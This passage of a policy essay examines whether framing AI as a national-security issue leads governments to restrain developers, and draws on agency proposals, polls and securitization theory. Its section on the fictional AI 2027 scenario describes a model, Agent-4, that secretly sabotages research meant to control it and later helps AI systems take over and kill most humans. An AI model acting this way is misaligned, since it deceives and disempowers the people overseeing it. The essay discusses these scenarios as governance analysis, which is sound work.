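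Under these measures, officials would learn about a danger but might not have the power to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill announced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026).

The most detailed plan for a permanent body is in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), written shortly after the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology and American competitiveness, wants Congress to create an AI security review agency by statute and, separately, to give the government a narrow power to act on the agency's findings. He argues that officials need this power so that they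 don't resort to unsuitable emergency laws, and need the agency so that their orders rest on sound findings.

The agency would normally examine a frontier model for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared, it could begin a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order, with a full written decision due within 30 days. Three days is very little time for a full examination, but Rasser points out that the agency would only be checking a specific claim against results it already had from the earlier review.

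Rasser would build the agency on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office in the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. One estimate Rasser cites puts the cost of an adequately equipped center at about $84 million a year. He would add specialists on loan from the National Security Agency and a secure computer system for classified work. This would give a civilian regulator access to secrets without handing AI to a security agency.

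### Why security arguments win over opponents of regulation

Supporters also argue that legislators who see most AI rules as government meddling usually accept that the government should keep weapons away from terrorists and hostile states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, credits national-security concerns, especially about cyber and biological weapons, with driving the early rules for frontier models in several countries. Wasil and colleagues note that a bipartisan Senate framework in 2024 raised the possibility of licensing systems above a certain level of computing power.

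The Trump administration is a more striking example, because it began by rejecting Biden's testing requirements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and that administration officials then showed interest in clamping down on AI risks. By May the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, was comparing a possible review of new models to drug approval. The James Madison Institute, a critic of the idea, said the White House was building something similar to Biden's requirement and "arguably more intrusive."

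This is good evidence that a security threat can lead people who had dismissed regulation to reconsider it. It is weaker evidence that they will accept binding rules, since allies of Silicon Valley pushed back and the executive order that followed in June disclaimed any mandatory licensing. It is also hard to separate the effect of the security argument from that of the event that prompted it. A model that could break into power stations might have alarmed officials just as much if its critics had called it a consumer-safety problem.

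Some writers would settle for preparation, partly because binding rules are hard to pass. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend building up the government's capacity now while avoiding overregulation in the short term. They think some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. Even a legislator worried about China could support such policies.

### Powers without a safety standard

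None of the three existing laws specifies how safe an AI model has to be. They use broad terms such as "national defense," "foreign policy" and "emergency" to define when officials may act, but they do not define what a developer must do to satisfy the government. Two officials could lawfully reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

Such discretion can also serve purposes other than safety. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, the legal scholar Kristian Stout warns that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later." Officials who began by screening for adversary access could later press developers about lawful content.

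Supporters of the security view reply that Congress can supply the missing standard. The AI Kill Switch Act has fairly concrete triggers. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, they include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. But waiting for 10 deaths is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a procedural test instead. CAISI would review safety, the export-control bureau could restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding, and Congress would set the evidence required for emergency action.

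Rasser would match the agency's response to the seriousness of the risk. A narrow "jailbreak," a trick that gets around a model's safeguards, might require only a software fix and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people with harmful aims, the agency could limit who had access and require more detailed records. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the agency would impose restrictions until the developer fixed those safeguards. An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order.

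This clearly improves on a choice between approval and a ban, but the agency would still have to define "moderate" and "high-risk." Rasser's scheme also concentrates on misuse after release. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the company gets into trouble while using its model internally, so a review before release could come too late. Resident inspectors would be more likely to notice the problem.

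### Would an agency built to win slow down?

Hendrycks and colleagues share much of the critics' concern about racing governments. They recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War thought it "better dead than Red." They therefore rely on the threat of sabotage rather than the judgment of whoever runs the project.

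Aschenbrenner relies more on the government's judgment. He thinks a government would at least treat the decision as seriously as a military one, whereas competing companies might rush ahead. But he admits that he is "not confident" a government project would be competent. The government's other interests could also affect its judgment. In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center describes a presidential memorandum on AI as a "study in conflicting impulses." Security agencies wanted as much commercial AI as they could get, and they worried about constraints that suppliers might build into it.

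An agency with these priorities would probably be much more willing to keep a model away from foreigners, or forbid the release of its weights, than to delay the next training run. Restricting access helps in a race as well as against terrorists, while a delay does not help in a race. The export laws fit this pattern, since they limit who may receive a technology but leave the developer free to build it and the government free to use it. A government could therefore use security powers to limit access severely and still do little about loss of control.

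Rasser tries to remove the conflict by arguing that review would help the United States compete. He says most of the 30 days would overlap with tests that companies already run, and foreign buyers might prefer models with a respected American certificate. He compares this to FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, which he says sped up their adoption. This is a sensible reason for a company to accept a predictable review, but it does not explain why the agency would hold back a model if doing so would actually cause the United States to lose its lead.

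### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Classified evidence may improve the government's tests, but it also makes the results harder to check. The Center for American Progress describes the administration's review of new models as a licensing system that operates in "near-total secrecy" and is voluntary in name only. The Brennan Center asks who would make the final decision on whether a model is safe, because tests of hacking ability are seldom straightforward.

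Aschenbrenner recognizes part of this problem. Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials this time. Congress would also control the funding. These checks would give elected politicians some influence over the AI project, but scientists and the public still could not examine its safety decisions.

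Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rival states use AI systems to inspect each other's projects. The system would study a project's code on site and tell the inspecting state only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspecting system, which is hard when the fear is that AI systems are not trustworthy.

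Rasser's answer relies on more familiar institutions. His agency would have to publish unclassified findings even when the evidence was secret, and courts could review its orders. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and Congress would fund it so it did not depend on fees from the companies it reviewed. Several accredited evaluators would compete to check the tests. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline or no independent evaluator confirmed the danger.

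An unclassified finding could tell the public that a safeguard had failed without explaining how to defeat it, much as security researchers often announce a software flaw before they publish the details. But most of Rasser's protections are meant to stop the government from restricting a model without good reason. They would do less for someone who believed the agency had approved a dangerous model, because that person could rely only on the published finding and because a missed deadline ends a restriction under Rasser's rules.

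## The case that interests and institutions matter more than framing

Both of these arguments assume that framing changes what governments do. Skeptics think that lobbying, ideology, party control and legislative rules would have produced much the same decisions under any framing, and that politicians use security language to justify what they already wanted.

The skeptics can find many examples in AI policy. In an April 2026 report carried by ArcaMax, an analyst named Khawam accepted that competition with China is real but said that people use the race narrative to advance policies that should stand on their own merits, from preemption of state laws to export controls. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, brought up China at a hearing about broadband permits. Supporters of regulation also use the argument. When the AI Policy Institute (2025), an advocacy group, polled voters on mandatory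 cybersecurity rules for AI companies, it offered protection from "foreign adversaries like China" as the argument in favor. Because competition with China is used to justify so many different policies, it cannot explain why a government chooses one over another.

Security language could still help a policy pass even if the people using it are insincere. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If Sacks is right, the word has an effect of its own, though skeptics like the remark because it suggests that the speakers are insincere. Abiri's charge that officials and companies use security rhetoric strategically also implies that the rhetoric has an effect, since using it would be pointless if it never changed a decision. Besides evidence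 of cynicism, skeptics therefore need to show that the decision would have been the same without the security language.

### Doubts about the power of words

Some of the skeptics' best arguments come from scholars of securitization. *'Securitization' revisited* reports Matt McDonald's view that the Copenhagen School cannot give full weight to both the power of the utterance and the agreement between speaker and audience. If the audience's agreement is decisive, an utterance cannot securitize an issue by itself.

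Thierry Balzacq distinguishes two views of context. On the "internalist" view, which he attributes to the Copenhagen School, calling something a security problem changes the situation by itself. On the "externalist" view, the situation exists independently and affects who gets a hearing. For example, a warning about Chinese AI from a Senate committee chair might lead to a bill, while the same warning from a junior member of the minority leads only to a press release. Party control and committee rules would then explain much of the effect that seems to come from framing.

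Researchers have also concentrated on securitizations that succeeded, which makes security language look more powerful than it is. The example of climate change helps correct that impression. American defense and intelligence agencies had called it a national security issue by 2019, but in 2022 the emergency powers that Martin discusses were still a proposal from legal scholars.

Andrew Neal, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, questions whether security issues ever leave ordinary politics. For *Security as Politics* (2019), he used archives and interviews with politicians to follow British security politics from the 1980s onward, according to the Centre for Security Research's *Book launch* (2021). Members of Parliament once left security to the executive, which Neal calls "institutionalized common sense." Sundaram (2021) explains in *Review* that MPs became more involved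 as security came to include energy, health and cyberattacks. In 2008 the Conservative MP David Davis resigned over the threat that a counter-terrorism bill posed to civil liberties. PRIO's *Book review* adds that Iraq left Parliament distrustful, and in 2013 it refused to support military action in Syria.

Neal concludes that nobody can seriously maintain that security is inherently "anti-political" when politicians are more active on it than ever. His evidence on why they became more active is weaker. *Security as Normal Politics*, his chapter on parliamentary committees, considers the possibility that committees became more active on everything, or took up subjects the government was already working on. Activity is also different from influence, and Mello and Peters (2018) treat the two separately in *Parliaments in security policy*. A committee could hold many hearings on AI without adding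 any limits on developers. Britain may also be unusual. Sundaram points out that in some other countries, politicians attach pork-barrel projects to security issues or use national security language in corrupt financial dealings.

These scholars' ideas lead to different expectations about AI. If the original theory is right, a successful security claim should take AI policy out of ordinary bargaining. Balzacq's externalist view implies that the same claim will succeed or fail depending on who makes it and where. If Neal's findings apply to the United States, security claims about AI should produce hearings, rival bills and party disputes. If interests and institutions explain nearly everything, a researcher should be able to predict the result from who lobbied, who held the majority and what the rules allowed, without reading the speeches.

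American events so far do not fit the original securitization theory well. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws made the AI race argument to the Senate, the audience whose consent they needed, and lost 99 to 1. President Trump later issued an executive order against state AI laws, which *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes as delivering a key industry priority. Framing may not be needed to explain why bills stalled in Congress in 2026 either, because congressional leaders can decline to hold a vote.

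### Experiments on the public

Securitization requires an audience to accept the argument, and survey experiments can test directly whether it does. Researchers randomly assign each participant a message, so a difference in the groups' answers is probably due to the message.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported an early experiment of this kind, on 2,000 Americans, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing else, while three other groups each read a short news article:

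- a National Security Council official calling for heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- the same danger of war, with Stephen Hawking urging people to use AI for the good of all.

Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The nationalist article had little effect on either answer. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but the Hawking article had no clear effect.

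The control group in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment had also read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only what a nationalist article added to a rivalry frame that everyone had already seen. The articles also quoted different people, and two warnings about the same war had different results, so the speaker may have mattered as much as the message. The results therefore do not establish that rivalry framing fails and hazard framing works. Zhang and Dafoe also did not ask about rules for AI companies.

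More recent work shows that framing can change support for such rules. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment on 2,142 Americans. Reading positive messages about AI's environmental effects made people less supportive of regulating it. This makes it harder to argue that opinions on regulation are fixed, although the experiment did not test security framing.

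In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a small pilot study from 2025, Zhang and Zu described an AI technology to 199 Americans, varying how advanced it was and which kind of country owned it. They asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. On a scale where higher numbers mean more encouragement, an advanced American technology averaged 3.5 and an advanced technology from a competitor averaged 2.6. The gap is large compared with the standard deviation of 1.1, but the sample is too small to give a precise estimate. The result suggests that rivalry makes people want to restrict the rival's products, which is different from wanting fewer limits on American companies.

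America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, came closer to testing that second effect. It asked voters whether they preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that would limit development, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for the fastest development rose by 14 percentage points to 33 percent, while 50 percent still preferred limits. The China argument apparently persuaded only a minority, and even this effect may be exaggerated, because the poll had no control group and people who hear the same question twice can often guess which answer the pollster hopes for.

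Security language does not clearly make regulation more popular either. In June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported how 1,007 likely voters responded to several descriptions of federal oversight:

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |

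Republicans liked security testing more than Democrats did, as supporters of security framing would expect, but Republicans liked safety testing even more. The proposals differed in more than the label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of framing. Still, it gives little support to the idea that conservative voters will accept AI testing only if it is called national security.

People may not need a frightening argument to support AI regulation. Engagious' consultancy report *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that participants supported six measures, including incident reporting and a "kill switch," whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, however, found that those who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation. Both findings could be true, because support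 can be high among people who are not worried and higher among those who are. The survey also found that political ideology made no difference, which is a problem for skeptics who explain AI policy by ideology, at least for public opinion.

### What Americans say about speed and China

By late 2026, most Americans were worried about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found more concern than excitement about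 AI, and a slight majority of respondents said it was developing faster than they had expected.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 85 percent of Americans agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have better AI than other countries. But for securitization to succeed, an audience has to accept the proposed measures as well as the threat, and most of the public does not accept weaker rules as a response to China. In the same survey, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for safety and security even if development slowed down, and only 9 percent preferred speed.

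Other pollsters have mentioned China in the question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a May 2026 POLITICO poll, which a blog reposted as *Poll* (2026), the China argument was strongest among Trump voters who identified with the MAGA movement. They split evenly, 42 to 42 percent, between making AI safe and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China. Among other Trump voters, 54 percent chose safety even if China developed AI faster.

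These questions come closest to whether the United States should slow down if China does not, but they make slowing down sound fairly painless. "Stricter rules" could mean a few weeks of testing. Support might fall if pollsters described a year-long pause during which Chinese companies released better models.

Republican and Democratic voters differ more over the rivalry with China than over AI safety. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered American leadership in AI important. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the two parties' voters supported mandatory safety testing equally. If politicians' positions reflected those of their voters, Republican leaders would talk about China more than Democratic leaders do but would regulate just as much.

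### Is the public the wrong audience?

Defenders of securitization theory can reply that the public's view hardly matters. Officials, legislators and judges are the people whose acceptance allows a government to act, and they may find the race argument far more convincing than voters do.

The polls support part of this reply. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that decides few votes. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, for instance, only 16 percent wanted to bar states from regulating AI, yet the idea kept coming up in Washington.

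But lobbying could also explain this pattern. A company cares intensely about a rule that most voters will never hear of, so it can often get its way whatever the public thinks. A legislator who has always opposed regulation may say that the race with China was decisive, but observers cannot easily tell whether that argument persuaded the legislator or was just an excuse.

The reply can also make the theory impossible to disprove. If researchers define the audience after a decision as whoever agreed with it, every decision will appear to have a persuaded audience. They need to identify in advance whose consent a measure requires. The moratorium on state laws clearly required the Senate's consent, and the Senate was not persuaded.

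### Separating framing from interest

When a security argument and a powerful lobby favor the same policy, it is hard to tell from the result which of them mattered. Federal preemption is therefore a poor test, since leading AI companies wanted it anyway. Export controls on AI chips are a better test because the government imposed them even though they cost Nvidia sales in China. Rivalry framing may have outweighed a large company's interests here, although other groups stood to gain from the controls. The government later loosened the controls, which suggests that the framing outweighed those interests only partly.

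Researchers can also look for moments when the framing changed but party control and legislative rules did not. The announcement of Mythos in April 2026 is close to such a case. The administration's interest in testing grew under the same president and congressional majorities, so fixed institutions cannot explain the change. But the available information and the lobbying changed at the same time as the framing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of framing.

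Researchers could test the effect of framing in an experiment on congressional staff. Each participant would read a memo about the same proposed testing rule, with the same costs and evidence, but the memos would describe the danger as Chinese competition, loss of control or harm to consumers. Researchers would then ask separately how strict the rule should be and who should enforce it. They might find, for example, that security language leads staff to prefer enforcement by a security agency without changing how strict they think the rule should be.

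Legislators may still vote differently from what their staff tell researchers. A study of real votes could focus on members who had no settled position on AI regulation, received little money from the industry and represented districts where few people worked in it. If members who heard a security argument changed their votes, and similar members who had not heard it kept theirs, lobbying would be a much less plausible explanation.

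## Whether the named threat is a rival state or the technology

Competition with China and loss of control over AI are both security concerns, but the first gives a government a reason to hurry and the second a reason to test. Critics who think security framing weakens restraint mostly have competition between states in mind, while supporters who think it produces restraint mostly mean the dangers of the technology. They therefore disagree partly about which threat governments name, and which one prevails when governments name both.

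### Two vocabularies in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells measured how American texts describe the danger. They collected 25 reports, orders, statements and articles from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, CNN and The New York Times. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk," "adversary" and "regulation," and counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together. The first codes came from securitization theory, and the researchers added more after an initial reading.

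Texts counted as threat-based if they named an opponent and called urgently for action, and as risk-based if they discussed underlying causes of harm, everyday dangers and conventional regulation. Two of the 25 texts fit neither pattern, including a 2024 State Department statement that mentioned no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

When these texts discussed an opponent, they seldom discussed rules in the same passage. The code "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" seven times and with "adversary" only once. "Risk" was a much more common code, but that explains only part of the gap. For every 1,000 uses of each of these three codes, "regulation" accompanied "risk" about 58 times, "threat" 18 times and "adversary" four times. "Militarization" showed the opposite pattern, accompanying "adversary" about 71 times per 1,000 uses and "risk" 24 times.

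The sharpest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The table gives each code's share of all codings in the document.

| Code | Commission report, 2019 | Biden's order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

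Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the commission's report, while in Biden's order "risk" alone made up 42.24 percent of the codings. They attribute the contrast mainly to institutions, since a national security commission has a mandate to look for adversaries. They also consider whether the party in power matters, because most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and the risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They call this pattern inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on AI in federal agencies leaned toward risk language.

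This comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. The two documents differ in author, administration, year and purpose, and ChatGPT was released between them. An executive order also directs agencies, so it would probably contain a lot of regulatory vocabulary whatever its author feared.

A later document shows how hard it is to infer a framing from word counts. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, but the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) found two mentions of China in it and complained that the plan lacked geopolitical perspective. The summary in *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. A researcher would need to read both the title and the priorities, rather than just count references to China, to see that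 the plan addresses rivalry as well as the technology's hazards.

The study has other limits. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for government documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their sample can't show how common security framing is in government as a whole. They report no check on whether a second coder would have tagged the passages the same way. The texts all date from 2024 or earlier. The most important limit for civilian restraint is that they studied language and not what happened to the rules, since a document can mention regulation often and still require little of developers.

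### When national measures protect other countries

Most of the scientific and technical texts in the study described the threat as one to humanity. The main exception was Aschenbrenner's essay, which described threats to the "free world", including China. Sears's history suggests that such national framing tends to make cooperation fail, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the result depends on which danger a government is trying to prevent.

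A government that fears terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of DNA orders. It would be acting to protect its own citizens, but people elsewhere would also be safer. Other governments might take similar steps, also out of self-interest, since none wants private groups to acquire such weapons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up their biological weapons programs on national security grounds and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

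A measure against a rival state can protect against other threats too. If the United States makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese theft, the weights also become harder for criminals to steal. But rivalry can equally lead governments to militarize AI, spend more on the race and take less care.

This shows that national security and the safety of humanity do not always conflict. But the favorable examples mostly concern access to dangerous capabilities, and protecting a model from theft does not make it safer for its developer to run.

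Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also doubt that many AI rules need security framing. They note that the reporting duties in Biden's order resemble ordinary practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals, but they think a government would probably need security framing to register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of capability. For the long run, they favor managing AI through risk-based rules and then through ordinary politics. They acknowledge that risk language also has drawbacks, since it can make insecurity feel permanent.

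### A worked example

The choice of threat can reverse a decision without any change in the evidence. In an invented example, officials are considering whether to delay a new model for more testing. The delay would cut the chance of a serious accident from 5 percent to 2 percent but raise the chance of losing the lead to a rival from 10 percent to 16 percent.

Officials calculate the expected gain by multiplying the 3-point fall in accident risk by the harm an accident would cause, and the expected loss by multiplying the 6-point rise in the risk of losing the lead by the harm that losing it would cause.

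| How officials see the stakes | Cost of an accident | Cost of a lost lead | Gain from delay | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is a security threat | 100 | 20 | 3 | 1.2 | Delay |
| Rivalry framing raises the cost of a lost lead | 100 | 100 | 3 | 6 | No delay |
| Hazard framing also raises the cost of an accident | 500 | 100 | 15 | 6 | Delay |

With these probabilities, the delay is worthwhile if an accident would be more than twice as bad as losing the lead. Critics and supporters of security framing could therefore both be right about their own cases, because framing a rival state as the threat removes the delay, while framing the technology as the threat restores it.

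Among other simplifications, the example holds the probabilities fixed, but an official preoccupied with China may also overestimate how much a delay helps China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese rules under which a chatbot must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of questions on sensitive political and social topics before its release. Some companies, including Baidu, waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Chinese models still narrowed the gap with American ones in the following years. The comparison is imperfect because the rules delayed releases, and a company could keep training new models while it waited.

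The two outcomes also affect each other. A country could lose its lead if a serious accident made the public demand a shutdown, which is another reason for delay. But a rival that took the lead might be more careless, making an accident more likely. The officials may also have better options, such as an agreement that both countries will delay.

The example also treats rivalry framing as only a higher number. In Wæver's account, a threat to survival is exempt from this kind of weighing. An official who saw losing the lead as such a threat would refuse any increase in the chance of losing it, whatever the estimated harm from accidents. If a second official felt the same way about loss of control, the two could not settle their dispute by arithmetic. The example doesn't specify who decides, either. A legislature and a secret committee could do the same calculation, but the public could challenge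 only the legislature's estimates.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a secretive committee faces a similar choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others after about 25 tabletop exercises. They offered it as a forecast rather than advice. Vice President JD Vance read it.

The scenario "AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal one of its models. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and soon requires clearances for people who work on the models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they will become whistleblowers. By August, officials are concentrating on the arms race, while a much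 smaller group plans for an AI that escapes control.

In September, tests suggest that the newest model, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging research into how to control it. Safety researchers want to stop using it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

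The story splits here into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The evidence and the American lead are the same in both, so the outcomes differ because two members vote differently.

In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, and Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, falls three months behind, and China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Earlier, the two-month lead was treated as too short to risk, and now a longer lead is treated as a reason to continue, so the decision does not really depend on the size of the lead. By 2030, AI systems control almost everything, and they kill nearly all humans.

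In the slowdown ending by AI Futures Project, public pressure and fear of Agent-4 sway the committee. OpenBrain shuts the model down, trains a weaker one whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead. But the government keeps competing with China. The president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively close the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. In 2028 the president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose" over a compromise with China. Some researchers beg for more time to check the latest model but do not get it. The two countries sign a treaty only after their AI systems have negotiated one.

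The two endings differ in how strict the limits on AI are, but hardly at all in who sets them. In both, a committee that grew out of a Defense Department contract makes the decision, and Congress has little influence over it. When a presidential candidate in the slowdown ending calls for congressional control, the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. In this story, treating the technology as the threat leads to a severe limit on the developer but not to civilian restraint. The story is fiction, so it cannot establish that a real government would behave this way, but it describes a coherent way for the first effect to occur without the second.

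### What the authors and critics have said since

Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered the race ending more plausible. They endorsed the decision to slow down but not everything that followed from it. Coauthor Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team had tried to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months was too short to make AI safe. They could not find a realistic one because the necessary geopolitical assumptions were too hard to justify. The slowdown therefore succeeds partly by luck. A government could recognize the hazard in time and still fail because it would not accept a long enough delay.

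Much of the criticism concerned dates. Lifland told AXRP that two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, had found real problems in the timeline model, but he rejected titotal's broader view that such forecasts have little value. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks moved from 2028 to 2030. His median for fully automated coding later moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, another coauthor, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Mistakes about dates affect how urgent the committee's problem is, but they do not make the choice easier.

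The AI Futures Project published its recommendations in July 2026. In its *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's view that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights," so that outsiders can check their safety work. This approach treats the technology as the threat and leaves much open to outside review, a combination that neither ending of *AI 2027* offered.

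Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not settle disputes over relative power. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This objection is strong because it applies even if both governments sincerely fear losing control. In the terms of the worked example, both might agree on how bad an accident would be and still disagree about who should bear the risk of falling behind.

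A commenter on the group's announcement raised the opposite concern, that the plan was too open. The commenter worried that if researchers keep publishing better algorithms, somebody may eventually build superintelligence on modest hardware. Citing American controls on radar and nuclear secrets, the commenter wanted to limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and make sharing it a serious crime. One author replied that such limits would probably damage the public's ability to judge AI risks. People may therefore want secrecy because they fear the technology itself, not only because they fear a rival state.

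### Whether more capable AI favors one framing

More capable AI makes a lead more valuable and an accident more harmful. In the worked example, if the harm from an accident and the harm from a lost lead both tripled, every decision would stay the same, because only their ratio matters. Capability could also change the probabilities. If testing a more dangerous model prevented twice as many accidents, a delay would be worthwhile whenever an accident was worse than a lost lead. But when AI speeds up AI research, a developer also loses more progress with each month of delay. At one point in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

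The evidence so far suggests that both framings, of the rival state as the threat and of the technology as the threat, have grown stronger. Transformer attributes the Biden administration's restrictions on chip sales to China partly to a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. People who expected AI to remain an ordinary product would have had little reason to believe this. In May 2026, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch predicted that the country with the best models and infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century," according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

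That July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message after months of cybersecurity scares and incidents in which they lost control of their own systems. The employees asked for the means to slow down, a weaker demand than an immediate slowdown. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?*, observed that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting a slowdown.

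Anthropic had warned about rivalry with China less than three months earlier. Its May paper on two scenarios for AI leadership in 2028 said, according to Fudan University, that Chinese laboratories could narrow the American lead to a few months through gaps in export controls and by training on American models' outputs. The two positions are compatible if the company, like Aschenbrenner, wants a lead that it can later use for safety. President Trump also put the lead first in May, when he postponed an order on AI oversight, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (JBizNews' *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*).

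Framing a rival state as the threat may have an advantage while evidence of the technology's danger is ambiguous. Officials can compare Chinese and American models whenever a new one appears, but they may not be able to prove that a developer is losing control of its AI until it has happened. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate over whether the greatest risks come from this uncertain period before human-level AI or from the race itself. A visible accident could quickly shift attention to the technology, and a surprisingly good Chinese model could shift it to China.

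## Nuclear control in the United States, 1945 to 1979

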